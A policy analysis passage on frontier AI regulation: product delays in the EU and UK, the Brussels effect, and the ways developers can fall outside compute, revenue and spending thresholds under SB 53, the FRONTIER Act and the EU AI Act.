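Companies withholding products is much better documented than companies relocating. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, provides the most systematic evidence. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

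The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, especially data-protection law, which restricts training on personal data. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The report has not been formally peer-reviewed, and its method relies partly on statements from companies, which have a reason to blame EU regulation for delays that have other causes.

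Most of the delays did not keep Europeans from using the best model available. The main exception was Claude 3 Opus, which reached European users of Anthropic's website 71 days late while it was the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. European programmers, however, could build applications on it from the same day as Americans.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused a delay, but its data end before the Act's duties on general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK, although they gave only selected organisations access to a few other models. GovAI suggests that American national-security concerns may now limit Europeans' access to models more than European regulation does, and cites the export controls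 that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos.

The EU and the UK have broadly similar data-protection laws, but companies held back more releases in the EU. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. If so, a government could prevent some withholding by giving clear guidance early, without weakening companies' obligations. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the report, wants policymakers to consider such delays when they design AI rules. She adds that the EU's review of its copyright rules could make the most advanced models harder to get if regulators apply the result too rigidly.

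Cases from 2024 fit this pattern. Meta paused its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta explicitly tied the delay to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). A month later, Meta also withheld its new Llama models that handled images, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The assistant reached 41 European countries in March 2025, but at first it could only answer text queries, according to Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week*. OpenAI released a voice feature in the EU in October 2024, after launching it elsewhere.

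Google launched AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, in the United States in May 2024 and then in more than 100 countries before bringing them to several EU countries in March 2025. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that Google, Apple and Meta all described such delays as prudent, while many European policymakers suspected the companies of trying to make a political point.

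### Apple's new Siri and the value of one feature

The most prominent current case is Apple's new assistant. *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 8 June 2026) reported that the assistant would not reach iPhones and iPads in the EU or China with that year's software. Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rival services work with their devices. Apple argued that it would have to give other companies' assistants nearly unlimited access to a user's phone, and that criminals could hijack those assistants to steal data.

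PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* (2026) describes Apple's alternative, an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent that would give rival assistants the same features safely. Apple offered to phase it in over 18 months while launching Siri AI. The European Commission saw this as a request for an 18-month exemption and refused. Its spokesman said the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's only", as PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* reports. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said much the same in Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

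The two accounts are compatible, because the law doesn't ban Siri AI but attaches a condition that Apple would rather not meet. Apple still planned to offer the assistant in the EU on its Mac computers, watches and headsets. The Commission has applied the Digital Markets Act to the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems but not to the Mac's, so Apple withheld the product roughly where the law applied. This suggests that Apple was responding to the law rather than protesting against Europe in general. It doesn't show whether Apple was mainly worried about its users' data or about losing users to Gemini and Claude.

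Apple has withheld one feature in Europe but still sells the phone there, which is consistent with the idea that companies won't give up a large market. Europe provides nearly 27% of Apple's sales. A company deciding whether to withhold a feature compares the cost of complying with the extra profit from that feature, which may be a small part of what it earns in the market. In the earlier example, suppose a new feature would add 2% to the company's $2 billion profit and cost $100 million to adapt. By withholding it, the company would forgo $40 million, save $100 million and keep its existing $2 billion profit.

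Delaying a launch can also save a company money. If a six-month delay loses $20 million in profit but gives regulators time to settle a question that would otherwise cost $50 million in legal work and redesign, the company saves $30 million by waiting. This helps explain why European customers see many delays but very few complete departures.

By October 2026 the new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant, Dots, had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026). On 2 December Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) reported that paying subscribers in Britain, which is outside the EU's AI and digital-markets laws, could now use Dots. These reports are consistent with GovAI's finding that delays had nearly disappeared, because that finding was about models, whereas these are products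 that often need access to a person's messages, accounts or device.

When a company withholds a product from Europe, a regulator may see this as a sign that the law is working. BEUC, a European consumers' organisation, told Euronews that companies must make new products comply before launching them, and that legislation should not be changed to fit the products. This is a good argument when the product harms its users. For example, if a phone assistant leaks messages, keeping it out of Europe protects Europeans.

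Withholding a model from Europe does little to protect Europeans from catastrophic risk. If someone elsewhere uses the model to start a pandemic, the disease will reach Europe anyway. Europeans would also lose the model's benefits, and their governments would lose leverage over its developer. A legislature should therefore worry more about developers withholding models when it writes frontier-safety duties than when it writes privacy rules.

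In the documented cases, the companies that withheld products blamed data-protection and competition law, so none of these cases shows that AI safety obligations cause companies to withhold products. A company can usually publish a safety framework or report incidents without redesigning its product, but a compulsory review before release would delay the product directly.

### Do large markets export their rules?

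If a company finds it cheaper to sell one version everywhere, a strict rule in a large market can change products in countries that never adopted it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. She argues that it requires a large market, a government able to enforce strict rules, a regulated activity that cannot easily move away, and a company that finds it too difficult or expensive to make separate versions. Consumer markets meet the third condition better than capital markets do, because people rarely move to another country to get a different chatbot.

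Lawyers call the effect *de facto* when companies choose to apply the rules elsewhere, and *de jure* when other governments copy them. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf distinguishes both from extraterritorial application. When the AI Act binds a Californian company that sells in Paris, the EU is using the sales hook described above. The EU exports its rules only if the company also follows them in Chicago, or if Illinois enacts them.

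Siegmann and Anderljung made the main case for expecting this in AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), before the Act had passed. They thought a *de facto* effect was likely for parts of the Act, particularly for large American technology companies with systems that are high-risk under the Act. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they reasoned that once a company has built a compliant product for the EU, selling it worldwide will sometimes be more profitable than offering a non-compliant version elsewhere.

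Europe has roughly twice as many monthly users of language models as the United States, according to a report by the investor Prosus described in The Decoder's *Europe's AI paradox is record adoption that funds foreign ecosystems*. Prosus campaigns for more European technology funding, and user numbers don't measure revenue, but a developer that left the EU would still lose many customers.

There is also some direct evidence. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still use the GDPR's terminology in their privacy policies, as other companies had done even where the law did not require it. The study found little sign of the AI Act's influence. Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act explicitly, and it did so in a supplementary document. But privacy policies are an unlikely place to find safety duties, and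 the Commission couldn't yet enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models when the study appeared.

Alex Engler argued in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the Act's effect outside Europe would be limited. He expected it to influence systems built into international online platforms more than those that a company tailors to a local customer. A firm that adapts its hiring tool for each employer can easily sell separate European and American versions. Apple goes further with Siri AI, treating Europe differently from America and, within Europe, phones differently from computers.

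A rule can also spread without achieving its aims. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect the AI Act to influence other countries but argue that this could reduce the global reach of EU policy. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that poorer countries that adopt European digital rules raise their own companies' costs and make those companies less able to compete with Western ones.

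Lately, pressure has gone the other way. CEPA describes a "Washington effect", in which European governments considered pausing the AI Act. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, was the first EU leader to ask for a pause, and said the rules were "confusing" without common technical standards. Axios notes that the EU has since delayed key parts of the Act after industry complaints. Companies have little reason to rebuild a product worldwide for a rule that may change before it applies. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* points out that much of the Act's implementation is unfinished, which makes any verdict premature.

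The strongest argument that frontier safety rules have a worldwide effect is that companies cannot easily limit training duties to one market. A developer that tests a model for biological misuse to comply with EU rules has also tested the model it sells in Brazil. But the five leading American companies had published safety frameworks before either the EU or California could enforce a duty to have one, so the rules may have formalised an existing practice. To show a Brussels effect, researchers would need to find a safety measure that companies adopted because of the Act and then applied where it wasn't required.

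*De jure* influence is easier to see between American states. New York, for example, adopted California's thresholds instead of the EU's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with rules abroad, finds that governments are converging on the broad outlines of frontier regulation but still disagree about definitions and scope. Those details determine which companies must comply.

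### When customers move instead

Displacement is hard to measure in AI because the duties are so new, but banking has a longer record. American regulators tightened the rules on banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Between 2007 and 2015, the share of new mortgages made by *shadow banks*, lenders that do not take deposits and therefore face lighter regulation, rose from about 30% to about 50%.

In a 2018 study in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru tried to find out how much of this growth came from regulation. They used the fact that tighter rules affected some counties more than others. For example, some counties had relied more than others on banks that later needed much more capital. If regulation pushed lending out of the banks, shadow banks should have grown more in the counties whose banks were under more pressure.

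The study applied this comparison to four kinds of pressure: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over earlier mortgages, and the transfer of some lenders to a stricter supervisor when the government closed their old one. In each case, banks reduced their lending more where the pressure was greater, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

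The researchers then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate how much regulation and technology contributed to the national growth. They attributed about 60% of it to regulation and about 30% to technology, mainly online lending. On the rounded market shares above, regulation would explain about 12 of the 20 percentage points. These estimates depend on the model. An earlier draft, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, put them at 55% and 35%. The evidence that regulation moved lending, which comes from comparing counties, is stronger than the evidence for exactly how much it moved.

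A narrow law can make the covered companies safer while business shifts to companies it doesn't cover. Seru (2019) concluded that evaluating a rule on banks requires analysing its effects on banks and shadow banks together. An AI regulator should similarly track who uses models the law doesn't cover, instead of judging the law only by how the covered developers behave.

The parallel with banks is weaker on price. Capital requirements make each additional loan more expensive for a bank, so they affect what it offers the next borrower. Most duties in the frontier laws cost a developer about the same however many customers it has. If a developer with $10 billion in sales passed on the full cost of a $100 million duty, its prices would rise by 1%. Few businesses would rebuild their software around another model to save 1%. They would be more likely to leave if the law delayed new models by months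 or made models refuse legitimate work, such as a security firm's requests to test its own network.

Substitution in banking also had limits. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the same market, found that shadow banks replaced banks in loans that lenders could easily sell to investors. They could not do so in loans that a lender had to keep and fund itself, because those required the kind of financing that banks have. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the difference between routine and frontier work. Customers who need a model to summarise documents can leave easily because many developers supply one, but very few developers can supply the most capable models, and most of those developers are covered.

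That limit is reassuring because customers who switch models for routine work add little catastrophic risk. If an accountant switches from Claude to a small uncovered model, the risk of a pandemic doesn't rise. Switching matters for safety if the customer wants help with something dangerous, or if the revenue helps fund the uncovered developer's efforts to catch up. A closer race could lead developers to cut corners on safety. However, Kimi K3's low price and open weights are enough to explain its appeal, and nobody has shown that safety duties on other developers drove customers to it.

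Researchers will struggle to repeat the mortgage study for AI. Buchak and his co-authors could compare counties because regulation affected local banks differently. A covered developer usually sells the same model in California and in Ohio, which has no frontier law, so a California duty affects customers in both states equally. The EU may offer a better comparison after August 2026, particularly with Britain. If European businesses move to uncovered models faster than similar British businesses, and the shift is largest where covered developers have delayed or restricted their products, that would be reasonable evidence of displacement.

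## How can a developer stay outside the rules without leaving?

A developer can stay in California, sell to Californians and still escape the heavier duties if its model or its revenue falls below a coverage threshold. Sometimes this happens by accident, when a developer builds a capable model in a way the threshold doesn't measure. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 seems to have stayed under every compute threshold for that reason. Stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay under the American threshold of 10^26 would be lawful avoidance, while crossing it and leaving part of the run out of the records would be evasion.

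Lawmakers can reduce accidental gaps in coverage by measuring something closer to the danger, and they can limit legal avoidance by drafting more carefully. They need inspectors and penalties to counter evasion. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a developer is outside the rules through accident, avoidance or evasion, because developers usually decide for themselves whether a law applies to them.

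Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them. They cite a New York City law that requires employers using automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The other 373 may have broken the law or may have concluded that it didn't cover their software, and outsiders couldn't tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". SB 53 has the same weakness, since a company that considers itself exempt doesn't have to tell anyone. The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, but it still relies on the provider to calculate the compute.

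### What a count of training operations leaves out

*California SB 53* (2025) counts computation from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same words. The AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training, and its explanatory recitals extend this to methods meant to improve the model before deployment, including generating synthetic data. The table applies these definitions to five ways of making AI more capable.

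| Source of capability | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning at the time of use | Not counted | Not counted on an ordinary reading |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Learning from another model's outputs | The new model's own training counts; the older model's training apparently doesn't | The same, but producing the outputs probably counts as synthetic data |
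| Several small models working together | Each model counted separately | Each model counted separately |

Reasoning models improve when they work longer on an answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2024 lecture in which OpenAI's Noam Brown compared the benefit to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. This is a developer's claim about its own method, but even a much smaller gain would weaken the link between training compute and capability.

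Adding the operations spent on answers to the total would not fix the threshold. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16 operations. The developer would have to answer ten billion questions this way before the total reached 10^26. The count would mostly measure how popular the model was. Letting the model reason ten times longer could make it much more capable on a given problem while barely changing the count.

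Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, concludes that European regulators would have to stretch the Act's compute wording "quite far" to cover this kind of capability. He also warns that if companies stop relying on ever larger training runs, more of them may reach the frontier by different routes, and regulators will no longer know in advance which few to watch. He wrote in January 2025, when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. Large runs have continued since then, so his worry has come true only in part.

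In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. American and European law both count the computation this uses, but they count every operation equally. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the later stages of training once took about 1% of a model's compute, and that by mid-2025 observers put the share at 10 to 20%. They expect reinforcement learning to deliver large gains for relatively little computation. Two models could therefore both use 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold, even if the one with more reinforcement learning were far better at finding software flaws.

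Synthetic data gives a developer more room to avoid the rules deliberately. Suppose it uses 4 × 10^25 operations to have an existing model write and check practice problems, and then 8 × 10^25 to train a new model on them. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but only 8 × 10^25 count if the law ignores data preparation. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't settle whether data preparation counts, so a developer near the threshold could move work there from training and argue that it had complied.

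In *distillation*, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating its training, and none of the current laws clearly counts the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. A company that distills another company's model may have no obligations under these laws. Even when one covered company owns both models, SB 53 requires its published framework and transparency reports to cover only frontier models, so they can leave out a capable student.

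Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a harder case, in which a developer uses a covered model to discover a much better training method, then uses that method to build a new model with far fewer operations. Legislators could treat the new model as covered because of its origin, but they would have to decide how much of the discovery was due to the covered model rather than people, and whether the next generation would also be covered.

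The final gap comes from counting each model separately. Ten models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations each use 3 × 10^26 in total, but none is a frontier model under California's rules, although all ten exceed the European threshold. A developer can link such models so that each handles part of a task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that hundreds of small models in parallel are less dangerous than a large one. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system built from several agents, so the design is an ordinary product choice and may have nothing to do with the law.

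American export controls had the same problem in the 1990s. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts how the government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. The threshold was 195 in 1991. As ordinary computers improved, officials raised it repeatedly, to 85,000 by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link many cheap machines, each below the threshold, into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using this measure until 2006.

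### Building on somebody else's model

A large company can also avoid training a base model. *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post written while the bill was pending, argues that a company with more than $500 million in revenue can license and customise another developer's model without becoming a large frontier developer. It predicts that most large companies will do this anyway, because training a frontier model is expensive and difficult.

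A reader of the post disputed this interpretation, and the statute partly supports each side. It defines a frontier developer by how much computing power "the person has used", which favours the post's interpretation. But it counts the original training run as well as later changes, which could mean that anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model is treated as having used the combined total. On that reading, a bank that gave a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations a little extra training would take on California's heaviest duties. The post cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies have sales above $500 million, so the question could affect many of them.

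The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a clearer rule. A company that modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The bank would fall far below that threshold. So would many people who strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, because doing so takes very little compute. The rule therefore doesn't cover every dangerous change.

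SB 53's wording may also let related companies avoid the rules by splitting a model's training between them. The law combines affiliates' revenue but doesn't explicitly combine their computing. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and its sister company applies another 2 × 10^25, the finished model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, although neither company does so alone. A court might treat the two as one developer, but a sentence in the statute combining affiliates' computing would be more reliable.

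### Weak points in revenue and spending tests

Thresholds based on money avoid most of these disputes about computation, but a company has some control over its accounts. Most obviously, it could split the business so that each part stays below the threshold. California's SB 53 addresses this by counting any affiliate that controls the developer, or that the developer controls, "directly or indirectly", but it doesn't define control. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, sets the test for control at 25% of voting interests and also counts the right to appoint most of the governing body or any other controlling influence. An investor with 30% of a laboratory's votes would clearly be an affiliate under Ball's draft but might not be one under SB 53.

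The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting error. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or stands in a similar indirect relationship to it. Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. A court would probably reject a reading that defeats the clause's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's wording.

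The timing of revenue matters more under a calendar-year test than under a rolling one. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer that earns $490 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028. A developer on track to finish 2026 just over the threshold could get the same delay by moving a $30 million contract from December to January. The FRONTIER Act uses a 36-month window that the developer recalculates every month, so postponing a payment by a month postpones coverage by only about a month.

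If the rules apply only above a spending threshold, a developer could try to stay below it by classifying costs differently. A laboratory that buys $2 billion of chips could record most of them as equipment for serving customers instead of for research. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on development, training, modification, security and evaluation, whether the company books it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years. Spreading out the expense therefore doesn't reduce the amount counted, but someone must still divide the cost of chips used for both research and serving customers. An investor could also supply computing power free or at a discount, which would lower the amount the laboratory "paid or incurred" without making its models any weaker.

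A revenue threshold can also cover the wrong companies. Bommasani and colleagues caution against ordinary measures of company size because small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models, while a large manufacturer may only be experimenting with AI. Anthropic's June framework (2026) counts only revenue from AI. That would exempt the manufacturer, but Google would have to decide how much of its search advertising income came from the AI in its search engine.

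Companies can also push for a higher threshold before a bill passes. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million as part of changes made to address opposition. The same changes removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Anthropic's suggested threshold also rose. Its July 2025 paper, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, gives revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion, as examples. Its 2026 framework gives $500 million. Anthropic's revenue is far above both $100 million and $500 million, so the change benefits smaller competitors rather than Anthropic.

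### A laboratory with money and no product

The thresholds differ most in how they classify a well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing. Suppose an independent American laboratory has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It earns $10 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion a year on AI research for the past two years.

| Rule | Compute test | Money test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
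| SB 53, heavier duties | Met | Not met: $10M against $500M a year | Escapes |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, "large" tier | Met | Spending met: $3B against $1B. Revenue not met: at most $30M against $50M over 36 months | Escapes |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Met | None | Covered if it offers the model in the EU |
| Anthropic's 2026 framework | Met | Met through spending: $1.5B against $1B a year | Covered |
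| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None | Met: $1.5B against $1B a year | Covered |
| Ball's draft, safety framework duty | None | Met: $3B against $1B over 36 months | Covered |

The laboratory is still an ordinary frontier developer under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, so it must report critical safety incidents, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop its work. But neither text would require it to publish a risk framework. Both require a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a laboratory that used its model only internally wouldn't have to publish one. Nor would it have to provide regular summaries of the risk from internal use, the duty most relevant to it, because both texts reserve that duty for the large tier.

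The example is hypothetical. Private laboratories rarely publish their compute, revenue and spending together, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a real laboratory is in this position.

Small changes to the case would change the result. If the laboratory belonged to a conglomerate with $10 billion in annual revenue, California would count the parent's revenue and impose the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act would do the same if its definition of an affiliate includes a direct owner. If the laboratory stayed independent but its revenue doubled to $20 million a year, its total revenue would pass $50 million within three years, putting it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier.

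The laboratory could stay outside the rules by turning down $10 million of business a year, less than 1% of its research budget. A company can escape a test that requires both high revenue and high spending by limiting whichever is cheaper to limit. Under Anthropic's either-or test, the laboratory would have to cut its research by a third, from $1.5 billion to $1 billion, which would defeat its purpose.

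Either-or tests also cover companies with high AI revenue but little research, some of which may be resellers with no dangerous work to supervise. Anthropic limits this problem by also requiring a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. This brings back some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but the threshold is ten times lower than California's, so developers have much less room to stay below it.

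### What regulators and courts can do about it

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to choose a threshold that matches the purpose of the duty. Legislators could use headcount or revenue to protect start-ups, for example, while test results would be more relevant for preventing misuse of a dangerous capability. The choice also depends on how early a developer can know the figure, how easily people can agree on a way to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it.

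Training compute is known early enough to trigger duties that apply during training. Test results are a closer measure of the danger, but they arrive only after training. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators shouldn't use compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely. The American laws use this filter, but follow it with a test of revenue, or of revenue and spending, which is a poor measure of what a model can do.

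The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the compute threshold misses. Designation is the most direct remedy for accidental gaps, because a regulator can respond to a capable model without first working out why the threshold missed it. But it makes the rules less predictable, since a developer may learn only after training a model that it owed duties. Officials could also use the power against a company they dislike. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with procedural and judicial checks on the agency's discretion.

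American regulators have much less freedom. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, but it allows the thresholds only to be raised. If better methods made models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions each year from January 2027, taking into account whether outsiders can verify them, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations.

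Ball and Ramakrishnan list several ways that other areas of law already deal with companies that divide themselves on paper. A court can "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible for a company that was never really separate from them. A bankruptcy court can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat nominally separate firms as one employer if they share management and operations, and bank regulators look for common control behind separate names. These methods are slow, though, and courts pierce the veil only reluctantly, so a clear affiliate rule in the statute is a better first defence.

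Ball and Ramakrishnan also think evasion would be easier to spot in AI than in most industries, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. Their argument is convincing for the corporate restructuring they have in mind. If a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research split into three companies with the same managers and building, its regulators, rivals and employees would all notice.

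The argument is less convincing for choices made inside a company, because nobody outside can see whether a developer counted its synthetic data or how it divided the cost of its chips. The argument also depends on the regulator knowing which companies to watch, and the regulator may overlook an obscure laboratory with a new training method.

Even when everyone can see what a company is doing, someone needs the power to respond. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply with the limits, then openly and lawfully sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. In October 2023 the department banned the modified chips and put the rule into effect in less than a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line, "I'm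 going to control it the very next day". She could say that because her department could change the line itself. Under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, closing a similar gap would take new legislation.

### What companies do near other thresholds

Companies in other industries adjust their size to avoid regulation. In France, many labour rules begin when a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. In a 2016 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that they clustered just below this threshold. More than twice as many firms had 49 employees as had 50, whereas the number of firms should decline smoothly as size increases if the rules had no effect.

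The researchers estimated the cost of the rules from the size of this distortion. A firm that stops at 49 gives up the profit from growing, so the rules must cost more if more firms stop there or if those firms would otherwise have grown larger. They put the cost at the equivalent of a 2.3% increase in labour costs, and the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The clustering is much firmer evidence than these figures, which depend on a model of how firms and wages adjust.

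Some of the clustering may also come from firms that grew past 50 employees but reported a lower number, which is closer to evasion than to avoidance. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, two French statisticians, reported in 2010 that the clustering was much weaker in payroll records than in the figures firms gave the tax authorities. A regulator that relied on only one of these sources could not have told evasion from avoidance.

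Large banks are a closer comparison, because there are few of them and supervisors watch them closely. Under international rules, each big bank gets a score for how much damage its failure would cause, based on its size, its links to other banks, its complexity and similar measures. A bank that scores at least 130 points must hold extra capital, starting at 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises to 1.5% at 230 points. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets that lowers its score from 232 to 229 needs $5 billion less capital.

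Banks have generally reported the underlying figures as of year-end. Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow (2022) studied this scoring system by comparing year-end figures with those from other quarters, and found that systemically important banks reduced several of the scored activities at year-end. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Both patterns suggest that the scoring rules, and not just a seasonal lull in business, explain part of the fall. In March 2024, the international committee that designed the system proposed using averages over the year instead.

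The bank study weakens the argument that avoidance is impractical when rules cover only a few firms. The banks were among the most closely supervised companies in the world, and they still adjusted to avoid the rules. Their small number made this easier to detect but did not prevent it, and researchers found it because banks report detailed figures every quarter.

Developers can use only some of these tactics to stay below AI thresholds. Temporarily shrinking a model wouldn't help, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count any model a developer has ever trained above the line. Revenue and spending are easier to shift, but the FRONTIER Act's rolling window limits the gain. As with the French firms, the temptation is strongest close to the line. A developer that planned a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5% and lose very little capability. One that planned 5 × 10^26 would have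 to give up four-fifths of the run, which makes no sense just to avoid publishing a framework and filing some reports. Heavier duties, such as continuous outside verification, would make larger sacrifices worthwhile.

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer doing what the French firms or the banks did. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may have an incentive to keep their models just below compute thresholds, but they give no example. Nvidia did something similar to keep its chips under export-control limits, but it is a supplier, and export controls are not safety duties.

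The lack of a known case is weak evidence that developers don't deliberately stay below thresholds. Garicano and his co-authors had data on thousands of firms, enough to see a break in the distribution of firm sizes, but there are too few frontier developers for a cluster to show. Outside estimates of training compute are also too rough to distinguish 9.9 × 10^25 operations from 1.1 × 10^26. Regulators would learn more by requiring any developer above half of a threshold to file its compute, revenue and spending each year, with an explanation of what it counted. A company that repeatedly finished just below the threshold would have to report that, and a false figure would be evidence of evasion.

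## Do the duties protect the covered companies from competition?

A developer below a coverage threshold can compete without paying for audits or risk frameworks, so exempting it should help new companies challenge the leaders. When Rep. Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Scott Franklin made this case, arguing that tying coverage to heavy research spending would spare start-ups. Critics predict the opposite because they think a few large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, and newcomers will become subject to those rules as they grow.

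If the duties cost only money, the threshold may be a small barrier to competition. Suppose investors value a developer at ten times its annual revenue, so one that reaches California's $500 million line is worth $5 billion. If the heavier duties cost $20 million a year, as in the earlier example, and investors discount future costs at 10% a year, the duties lower the company's value by about $200 million, or 4%. Few investors would refuse to back a start-up because its success might be worth 4% less. If the duties instead applied from its first day, the start-up would have to pay $20 million a year when it might have no revenue.

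A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. A law that exempts small rivals doesn't raise their costs until they grow large enough to be covered, but it could affect competition among the covered companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had more developed safety programmes than xAI or Meta when SB 53 took effect, so the same duty may cost them less.

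### Why five companies organise more easily than a thousand

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often get their way in politics. A favourable law benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each member would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. A member will pay for a whole campaign by itself only if

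F × V > C,

where V is what the group gains, F is that member's share of the gain and C is the cost of the campaign.

A change in the law might be worth $100 million to a group and cost $10 million in lobbying. If five companies share the gain equally, each receives $20 million, and any one of them would pay for the campaign alone. If a thousand start-ups share it equally, each receives $100,000. They would all be better off if each contributed $10,000, but many would pay nothing, because one missing contribution would be obvious in a group of five but not in a group of a thousand.

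Olson's argument predicts who will organise, but not what they will ask for. It also applies only when a group's members want the same thing, and the leading AI companies often don't. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was an early donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Meta put $65 million into the midterm campaigns and then took back $25 million, according to a reporter's post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

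Start-ups can also overcome this problem through their investors. A venture capital firm that owns a fifth of those thousand start-ups would receive $20 million of the $100 million gain, enough to justify paying for the campaign. Olson's reasoning therefore suggests that investors will do much of the lobbying for small developers, as they have done on AI.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic shaped the state laws

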